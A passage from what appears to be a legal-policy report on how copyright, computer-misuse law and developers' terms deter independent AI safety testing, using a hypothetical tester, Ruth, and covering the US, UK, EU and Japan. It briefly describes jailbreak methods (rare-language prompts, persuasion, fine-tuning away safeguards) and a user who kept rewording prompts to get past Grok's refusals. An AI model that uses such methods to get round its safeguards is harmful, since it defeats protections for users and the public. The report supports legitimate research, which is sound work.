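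The Librarian of Congress first granted an exemption for text and data mining in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021). It lets university researchers, but not Ruth's nonprofit, decrypt e-books and films for analysis. The researchers must protect the copies with adequate security. The e-book exemption excludes collections compiled specifically for text and data mining, so researchers cannot use it to unlock a commercial dataset of that kind.

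At first, a university could give outsiders access to its collection only for joint work or to repeat a study. The 2024 rulemaking let researchers at other universities use it for their own studies. Authors Alliance's *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes the rest of the exemption as largely unchanged, though the rulemaking also added a disclosure requirement. The sharing change is more valuable for AI testing, because one university could prepare a corpus of novels and others could use it to test different chatbots without each buying and decrypting the same books.

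The exemption will probably continue. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, intends to recommend renewing it for three years from October 2027, according to the Association of Research Libraries' *ARL Weekly News Roundup* (2026).

### The 2024 request for AI research

In the same round that widened the mining exemption, a petitioner named Weiss asked for permission to bypass technical measures on generative AI models to study their biases. The Hacking Policy Council, HackerOne, the policy firm OpenPolicy and a group of academic researchers supported the request and asked for a broader version covering "trustworthiness" research, which would have included discrimination, infringement, toxicity and other harmful outputs. The Justice Department and members of Congress also wrote to the Copyright Office in favour of legal protection for AI research.

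The opponents included ACT, an association of software developers, and a coalition of copyright owners called Joint Creators. Two organisations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs also objected, fearing that an exemption for anything containing generative AI would eventually cover disc players and televisions. Joint Creators argued that the researchers were really complaining about terms of service, which the Office had no power to waive.

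The U.S. Copyright Office refused the request in October 2024 and gave its reasons in *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). It accepted that the research was probably lawful under copyright, since all four fair use factors would favour the researchers even if a developer could establish an infringement claim. But it found that Section 1201 was not the obstacle to their work, because a developer can close an account or withdraw a model with or without that law, and the testing they described probably did not count as circumvention.

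The supporters identified three obstacles: accounts, limits on how quickly users can send requests, and safeguards against unwanted answers. The Office agreed that a login normally controls access to a work, and that breaking into a login system could violate Section 1201. But someone who opens a new account signs in with valid credentials, even if doing so breaks the terms. Most district courts that have considered the point do not treat this as circumvention.

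The Office reasoned that an access control requires users to supply something, such as a password, while a rate limit only requires them not to send requests too quickly. A researcher who waits between requests is obeying the limit. The Office was less sure about researchers who disguise where their requests come from, because it had little evidence, but it did not think this involved circumvention either.

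The safeguards matter most for task (c). A password prompt blocks access until the user enters the right information, but a chatbot answers a practically endless range of prompts and refuses only some of them. Safeguards also fail on ordinary requests. In one study the Office cited, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of the phishing-related content that such requests produced. A jailbreak prompt passes through the same system as any other prompt, and the Office saw no sign that jailbreak prompts disabled anything. If the developer objects to the answer, its objection is based on the terms.

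The Office also noticed that part of the supporters' draft covered testing on a computer network only with permission from the owner or operator. Uninvited testers don't have that permission, and testers who do have it would not need the exemption.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed the reasoning despite the refusal, because a researcher threatened with a Section 1201 claim can now quote the government's analysis in reply. The analysis doesn't give researchers immunity, since the Office relied on limited evidence and a judge may disagree with it. The Office's findings on new accounts also concern only Section 1201, and it said it was not approving the practice. Ruth's return after a ban may therefore be access without authorization under the CFAA even though it is not circumvention.

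The refusal also leaves a gap for research on encrypted software. A separate exemption already covers good-faith security research, so a researcher might be able to decrypt the software in a talking toy with a small built-in language model to see whether a stranger could listen to a child. That exemption might not apply if the researcher wanted to know whether the toy repeats racial stereotypes. The Office heard no examples of research on such devices in 2024.

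Supporters have another chance in the current round. Petitions were due on August 24, 2026. The U.S. Copyright Office has reviewed 43 requests to renew existing exemptions and intends to recommend all but one. The Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) groups the new and expanded requests, along with the disputed renewal, into ten classes. The outline does not state whether any of them covers AI trustworthiness research. Supporters' first comments are due on December 7, opponents' comments on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22.

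### The UK Computer Misuse Act

British law is harsher as written. Under section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence if she makes a computer perform any function, intending to access a program or data that she knows she isn't authorised to access. She doesn't need to succeed, obtain anything or cause any damage. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

In 1997, in a case similar to *Van Buren*, the English High Court upheld the acquittal of two police officers who had obtained car details from the police computer for private reasons. Two years later, the House of Lords criticised the reasoning in that case and held that an American Express employee authorised to view some customers' accounts was not therefore authorised to view others. On that approach, Ruth commits no obvious offence by sending unwelcome prompts through her own account, since she is entitled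 to use the chatbot, though a developer could argue that it consented only to certain kinds of access. Ruth would be at greater legal risk if her prompts exposed another customer's data, or if she returned after a ban that she plainly understood.

The Computer Misuse Act has no defence for research in the public interest. In February 2026, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, told Parliament that the government was still reviewing the Act (Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2026)). The next day, the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer proposed a clause requiring ministers to review the need for a defence within a year (TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026)). In the King's Speech in May, the government included reform of the Act in a planned National Security Bill. CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King's Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act* called this a turning point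 but said the test would be whether the bill contained a clear and workable defence.

Researchers were soon less enthusiastic about the details. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, told the news site The Record that researchers had hoped for a legal safe harbor and that the proposal was "much narrower". The Record also asked Britain's National Cyber Security Centre how many of its own staff hold chartered status, a professional qualification, and the centre declined to say. If the defence depended on a credential like that, Ruth would probably not qualify.

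Even a generous version of the defence might not cover her. The CyberUp Campaign wants to protect vulnerability research and threat intelligence, which is the study of how attackers operate. An industry comment in Computer Weekly supported a public-interest defence because AI tools can now search for security vulnerabilities very quickly. Neither concern clearly extends to testing whether a chatbot recites novels or insults its users. Until Parliament passes a defence that covers testing for such flaws, British testers have to rely on having authorised access.

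### EU and Japanese law

The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems is better for testers. It requires member states to punish intentional access without right when the offender gets past a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Under one of its recitals, breaking a user policy or terms of service should not create criminal liability if the breach is the only reason the access was unauthorised. This is close to Judge Bates's view in *Sandvig*. But the directive sets only a minimum, so national laws can be stricter. A prosecutor might also still argue that a chatbot's safeguards are a security measure. Some countries have added protection for researchers. Since 2023, Belgium has shielded people who find and report security vulnerabilities, if they meet certain conditions.

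Japan's unauthorised access law of 1999 covers computers that check a user's identity, typically with an ID and password. It prohibits using another person's credentials, or entering information or commands that get round the check. Ruth's jailbreaks do neither, because the system has already identified her and the safeguards control what it writes for her. Opening a new account in her own name doesn't obviously fit either prohibition.

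Good intentions are not a defence in Japan. In 2003 a researcher at Kyoto University found a flaw in the website of a software copyright association and demonstrated it at a conference, using people's personal data. A Tokyo court convicted him in 2005 and gave him a suspended sentence.

### Outputs that are illegal to create

Some content is illegal to make or possess however a tester obtains it. The clearest example is sexual images of children, including realistic images made entirely by AI. US federal law has no general exception for researchers testing whether an image generator will produce them. The Hacking Policy Council mentioned synthetic child abuse material in 2024 among the harms that testing might expose, but an exemption from Section 1201 would not have made the images lawful. A developer's promise cannot make them lawful either, because a company cannot waive the criminal law.

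This is a problem for safety that only legislation can solve, because the public has a strong interest in knowing whether a generator can make such images. In November 2025, while Parliament was considering the bill that became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the British government proposed allowing authorised organisations, including AI developers and child-protection charities, to test models for this ability. Ruth should leave that test to an organisation with legal authority to run it.

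## How much research the law and the terms deter

Ruth could probably defend most of her project in court, but a nervous colleague, a university lawyer or an alarming paragraph in the terms can stop a study before it starts, without anyone suing her or closing her account. Supporters of safe harbors think research is often deterred this way. They can cite some reprisals against testers and researchers' accounts of their own caution, but neither reliably shows how much research is lost.

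### Reprisals against AI testers

By March 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so nobody else can check how many suspensions there were, how long they lasted, or whether the companies knew they were dealing with researchers. The missing details also leave the rate of suspension unknown, which matters because ten suspensions would be alarming among 50 testers but not among 5,000.

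The best-documented case is Reid Southen, an artist who later co-wrote the safe harbor paper. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus showed that Midjourney's image generator could produce near-copies of film frames. Midjourney banned Southen after he reported his first results, and again after he opened a new account. The company also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to start again. He and Marcus still published their findings.

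OpenAI's hacking accusation against the *New York Times* also did less damage than it might have done to a smaller tester. OpenAI made the accusation in a 2024 motion to dismiss parts of the newspaper's copyright lawsuit, not in a lawsuit of its own, and the newspaper's main claims went ahead. The *Times* has lawyers to answer such an accusation, whereas Ruth might well stop testing if she received one.

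In July 2026, xAI sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man it accuses of using its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of children. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* describes this as apparently the first case an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output. If so, no developer had previously sued a safety researcher over a model's output. A developer could still have sued a researcher on other grounds, or sent a threatening letter that the researcher never made public.

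Some of xAI's allegations against Harwood would also describe ordinary red teaming, although he is not a researcher and faces separate criminal charges. The company says he wrote misleading prompts to get round Grok's safeguards and kept altering the prompts when Grok refused. PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026) reports that xAI also says he caused "significant legal risk and reputational damage". A developer could make similar complaints about a tester who published embarrassing results, though a court would probably have much more sympathy for the tester than for Harwood.

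Governments can discourage testers too. During a dispute in June 2026 over the security of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, Anthropic brought in a well-known security researcher to help assess concerns that Amazon had raised. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that the Trump administration then portrayed the researcher as a "radical Democrat", and that there was wider concern that the government was creating unwritten rules for AI security research. A developer's promise not to sue would not have protected the researcher from being portrayed this way.

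### What happened to social media researchers

Social media companies faced uninvited researchers years before AI developers did. New York University's Ad Observatory studied political advertising on Facebook with a browser extension that sent researchers the ads volunteers saw. Facebook demanded in October 2020 that the project stop collecting data, and disabled the researchers' accounts in August 2021. It said it was protecting users' privacy under an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, but a commission official publicly replied that the agreement did not bar exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook didn't sue, and volunteers could keep using the extension, but the researchers lost access they also needed for other work.

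About 1,500 volunteers installed a browser extension from AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit in Berlin, so that it could study which posts Instagram showed them. In May 2021 Facebook, which owned Instagram, told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke its terms and mentioned "more formal engagement" if they could not resolve the matter. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue, which Facebook denied making. That July, AlgorithmWatch ended the project and deleted the data. This is unusually clear evidence of deterrence, and the public knows about it only because AlgorithmWatch spoke out.

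X sued the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in 2023, claiming that it had broken the site's terms by scraping posts for its research and had cost X tens of millions of dollars in advertising. The CCDH won the first round when Charles Breyer, a federal judge in California, dismissed the case on March 25, 2024, in the *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)* (Knight Institute, 2024). He concluded that X wanted to punish the CCDH for its speech. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, had argued in a brief supporting the CCDH that companies should not use contract claims to recover damages for criticism.

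X appealed. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one appeals judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. The appeal was apparently still undecided in early December 2026.

A defendant with a strong case can still face large legal bills. X also sued Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that had reported finding large companies' ads next to pro-Nazi posts. X complained that the group had set up an account and refreshed its feed until such pairings appeared, much like xAI's complaint about repeated prompts. X also sued in Ireland and Singapore. In December 2025 an American appeals court overturned an order blocking those foreign cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). Media Matters said it had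 spent millions of dollars fighting X.

These lawsuits may have affected people X never sued. In September 2023, soon after X sued the CCDH, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed people who studied the site. Respondents described 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms, Reuters reported, and most feared a lawsuit from X. But X had also replaced free research access to its data with expensive paid access that year, so the survey does not show how many of the 104 projects would have continued without the legal threat.

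Some of this applies to chatbots. Breyer's reasoning would help Ruth in California if a developer claimed that her report had driven away customers. Facebook's privacy argument would be weak against her, because she collects only answers to her own prompts. However, she would find it harder to continue after a ban than the Ad Observatory did. She could ask volunteers to enter her prompts from their own accounts, but they might then break the developer's terms and lose those accounts too.

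### What AI testers say about themselves

Longpre and colleagues describe several ways AI testers hold back. Many wait to see what happens to the first people who try something, then copy only what went unpunished. Some share their findings only with close contacts because they don't know whether the developer will object to publication. Others choose safer subjects, such as text instead of images, or ordinary chatbots instead of models that can use tools.

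Deterrence would be easy to miss if it led researchers to change what they study rather than stop publishing. Suppose Ruth plans to test whether an image generator copies photographs, but tests a chatbot with newspaper articles instead because she expects less trouble. She still publishes a paper, so a count of papers would not show that the terms had changed her research.

The descriptions come from informal discussions among the authors and colleagues in the field. They did not use a questionnaire, and the paper does not say how many people took part. The authors acknowledge that the sample was skewed because it left out people who had decided against safety research, lacked access to the companies' systems, or feared legal liability too much to begin. Those omissions probably make deterrence look less common than it is. But the authors were campaigning for safe harbors, and people who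 have had trouble with a developer are more likely to join such a campaign, which could make deterrence look more common. It is hard to know which bias is larger, so the discussions show that these kinds of caution exist but not how common they are.

### How copyright exceptions work in practice

There is more evidence about researchers who copy articles and books, as in Ruth's task (a). Most of it comes from universities and libraries that want to mine publishers' collections, so it concerns TDM in general, not AI testing.

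In research finished in July 2025, De Bruijn and colleagues used interviews and questionnaires to study the EU's research exception, Article 3. They heard from the Dutch national library, several Dutch universities, the publisher Elsevier, a federation of media rightholders and a few policy experts. The institutions were unsure what "lawful access" meant, for example whether it includes digitised works they receive through another organisation. They also didn't know how far publishers could restrict mining or charge extra for it once a library had paid for access.

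In practice, publishers often set the limits. Interviewees described a cap of 100 articles a day, which researchers had to work around by downloading batches of 50. At 100 a day, Ruth could collect 1,000 articles from one publisher in ten days, but a linguist who wanted a million would need more than 27 years. Some publishers also require researchers to delete the texts after a project, though other researchers may need them to check the results.

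Many contracts still contain the bans on research mining that Article 7 makes unenforceable. Ana Lazarova examined 100 contracts in a 2024 study cited by De Bruijn and colleagues. Nine permitted mining, and the other 91 prohibited it, restricted it or were unclear. A researcher who reads such a ban may give up without learning that it is unenforceable. The Dutch national library said that researchers who wanted to mine its collections were generally unfamiliar with the exception.

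The Amsterdam study covers mostly Dutch institutions and gives no estimate of how many projects they lost. It also found obstacles that a clearer exception would not fix. Delft University of Technology, for example, said its computing infrastructure was not yet suitable for large-scale mining.

*Towards a Digital Knowledge Act* (Senftleben, Szkalej and Valk, 2026), a later study that covers more countries, draws on 17 interviews with 20 experts at institutions in nine EU countries and the UK. Communia, which campaigns for broader copyright exceptions, paid for the research, though the authors say they worked independently.

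Many interviewees had seen a publisher's system cut off a whole institution after one person downloaded a lot of material. Some reported dozens of such incidents a year, and one said that restoring access could take from a few days to several weeks. Hundreds of other people may lose access to journals as a result, so a librarian has good reason to discourage the next project. One university made users sign a promise to stay below a download limit. An interviewee explained that copyright specialists may advise against a project whenever there is legal risk.

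Senftleben and colleagues also found that researchers had abandoned one project after publishers refused them permission to mine some material. If Article 3 covered the work, the researchers may not have needed permission. Some newer licences would worry an AI tester even more, because they exclude "any use in connection with AI". Ruth's university colleagues might read that as a ban on comparing articles with a chatbot's answers.

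The *Survey on Technological Protection Measures* (2024) gives some idea of what triggers the blocks. Researchers at the universities of Glasgow and Liverpool questioned both institutions and individuals. Senftleben and colleagues report that heavy downloading accounted for 46% of the suspensions respondents described and text and data mining for 11%, while 8.5% had no discernible reason. Some of the heavy downloading may also have been mining, so 11% could be too low.

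The survey also covered formal procedures for getting past technical locks, such as the encryption on Ruth's e-books. Erickson (2026), in *After CDSMD*, reports that only 38% of the 92 institutions studied had used one. About half of the requests took a month or longer, 9% were refused and about 10% never got an answer. He recommends giving rightsholders 72 hours to respond, as Bulgaria and Slovenia already do.

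These percentages do not describe European libraries as a whole. CREATe, the Glasgow research centre, advertised what appears to be the same survey to people with experience of technical locks, and gave a university blocked because of mining as an example. People who had never had a problem had little reason to answer. A 2020 survey by European research libraries has the same weakness because it asked for examples of blocking. It also took place before EU countries had to implement the research exception. The reported blocks lasted between 24 hours and two and a half months, according to Research Professional News' *‘Right to mine’ text and data reportedly being stymied, despite legal protections*.

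Knowledge Rights 21 asked about deterrence more directly in a newer survey, the *KR21 Pulse Survey*. It asked what libraries and researchers would most likely do if a contract term prevented mining that the law allows. Respondents could answer that they would stop, consult a lawyer or allow the work anyway. The survey closed on September 30, 2026, and the organisation had apparently not published the results by early December. The results will only describe what people expect to do, and the respondents are again volunteers.

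### Evidence that testing continues

The strongest reason to doubt that the terms deter much research is how much people publish despite them. In the safe harbor paper, Longpre and colleagues themselves cite about 20 papers, nearly all from 2023, in which outside researchers attacked released models. The methods included translating prompts into less common languages, persuading models to break their rules, and retraining them through their APIs to remove safeguards. Several of these colleagues, including Zheng-Xin Yong and Patrick Chao, had published such attacks.

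Researchers have continued testing since then. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, extracted books from commercial chatbots. A university team with a sensible disclosure plan can evidently do work very similar to Ruth's, even when the results could help copyright owners sue.

Longpre and colleagues found that many researchers were hesitant about red teaming OpenAI's models, although the company often did not enforce its usage policy strictly. A rarely enforced rule probably has little effect on experienced researchers who know that others have broken it without penalty, but it may still deter newcomers who take the terms literally. The result could be many papers from well-connected laboratories and few from journalists, artists or small nonprofits.

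Publishers told De Bruijn and colleagues that text and data mining had increased since the 2019 directive. Paul Keller, an expert on EU copyright policy, thought the research exception had mainly protected universities from unfair licences and had not yet enabled research that was impossible before. Both could be true, since more people may be mining with better tools while some still give up because of the law.

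The popularity of open-weight models such as Llama is harder to interpret. The terms of hosted models may have pushed researchers towards Llama, but researchers also need things that commercial chatbots seldom provide, such as access to the model's internal calculations and a version that won't change during the experiment. A researcher who needs both would choose Llama even if every developer promised never to suspend her account. The number of papers about Llama therefore cannot show how many researchers would have preferred to test a commercial chatbot.

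The law and the terms probably change what people test, and who tests it, more than they reduce the total amount of testing. This judgment is tentative because many studies could be missing even when many are published. If researchers published 300 studies in a year and abandoned 100 for legal reasons, the field would look busy despite losing a quarter of its potential output.

### How to measure research that never happens

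Abandoned projects seldom leave a public record. A researcher may drop an idea before telling anyone, and legal advice against it is usually confidential. A researcher who is short of money and also worried about a lawsuit might give either as her reason for stopping, and a survey that asks whether she feels "chilled" by the terms would encourage her to choose the lawsuit.

One could estimate deterrence by comparing developers before and after a policy change. For example, OpenAI widened its safe harbor in early 2024, so someone could count red-teaming papers about its models and Anthropic's in the year before and the year after. But researchers also follow new and popular models, so an increase in papers about OpenAI's models might reflect a new release rather than the safe harbor.

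A randomised study would be better. A research funder could find 400 teams that had applied for money to test a hosted chatbot, record their plans before any lawyer reviewed them, and fund them all. The developer would give 200 teams, chosen at random, a signed promise not to sue them or suspend their accounts if they followed published rules. The other 200 would work under the ordinary terms. After a year, the funder would check which teams had carried out the test they originally described, including the subjects they had planned to cover.

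If 75% of the protected teams and 60% of the others carried out their original plans, the best estimate would be that the promise let an extra 15 teams in every 100 do so. With groups of this size, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points, so the real effect could plausibly be anywhere from six to 24 points. The funder would also need to record account suspensions to tell whether the unprotected teams gave up because they were afraid or because the developer had closed their accounts.

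The same method could measure the effect of uncertainty about copyright. The funder could give half of a group of universities a lawyer's written opinion that Article 3 covers their planned corpus, and see whether they build it more often than the other half. If they do, clearer guidance might allow some of the deterred research to go ahead without any change to the law.

Neither experiment would include people who were too worried to apply. To reach them, the funder could survey a random sample of people who have published on machine learning, as well as journalists and artists who write about AI. Before mentioning legal risk, the funder should ask them about particular projects they considered in the past year and what happened to each.

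Some of the deterred projects may be harmful, such as a plan to publish working jailbreaks without warning the developer. Independent reviewers could rate each plan for its likely value and danger without knowing whether the team had received the promise. The funder could then estimate how much useful research and how much harmful research the terms prevent.
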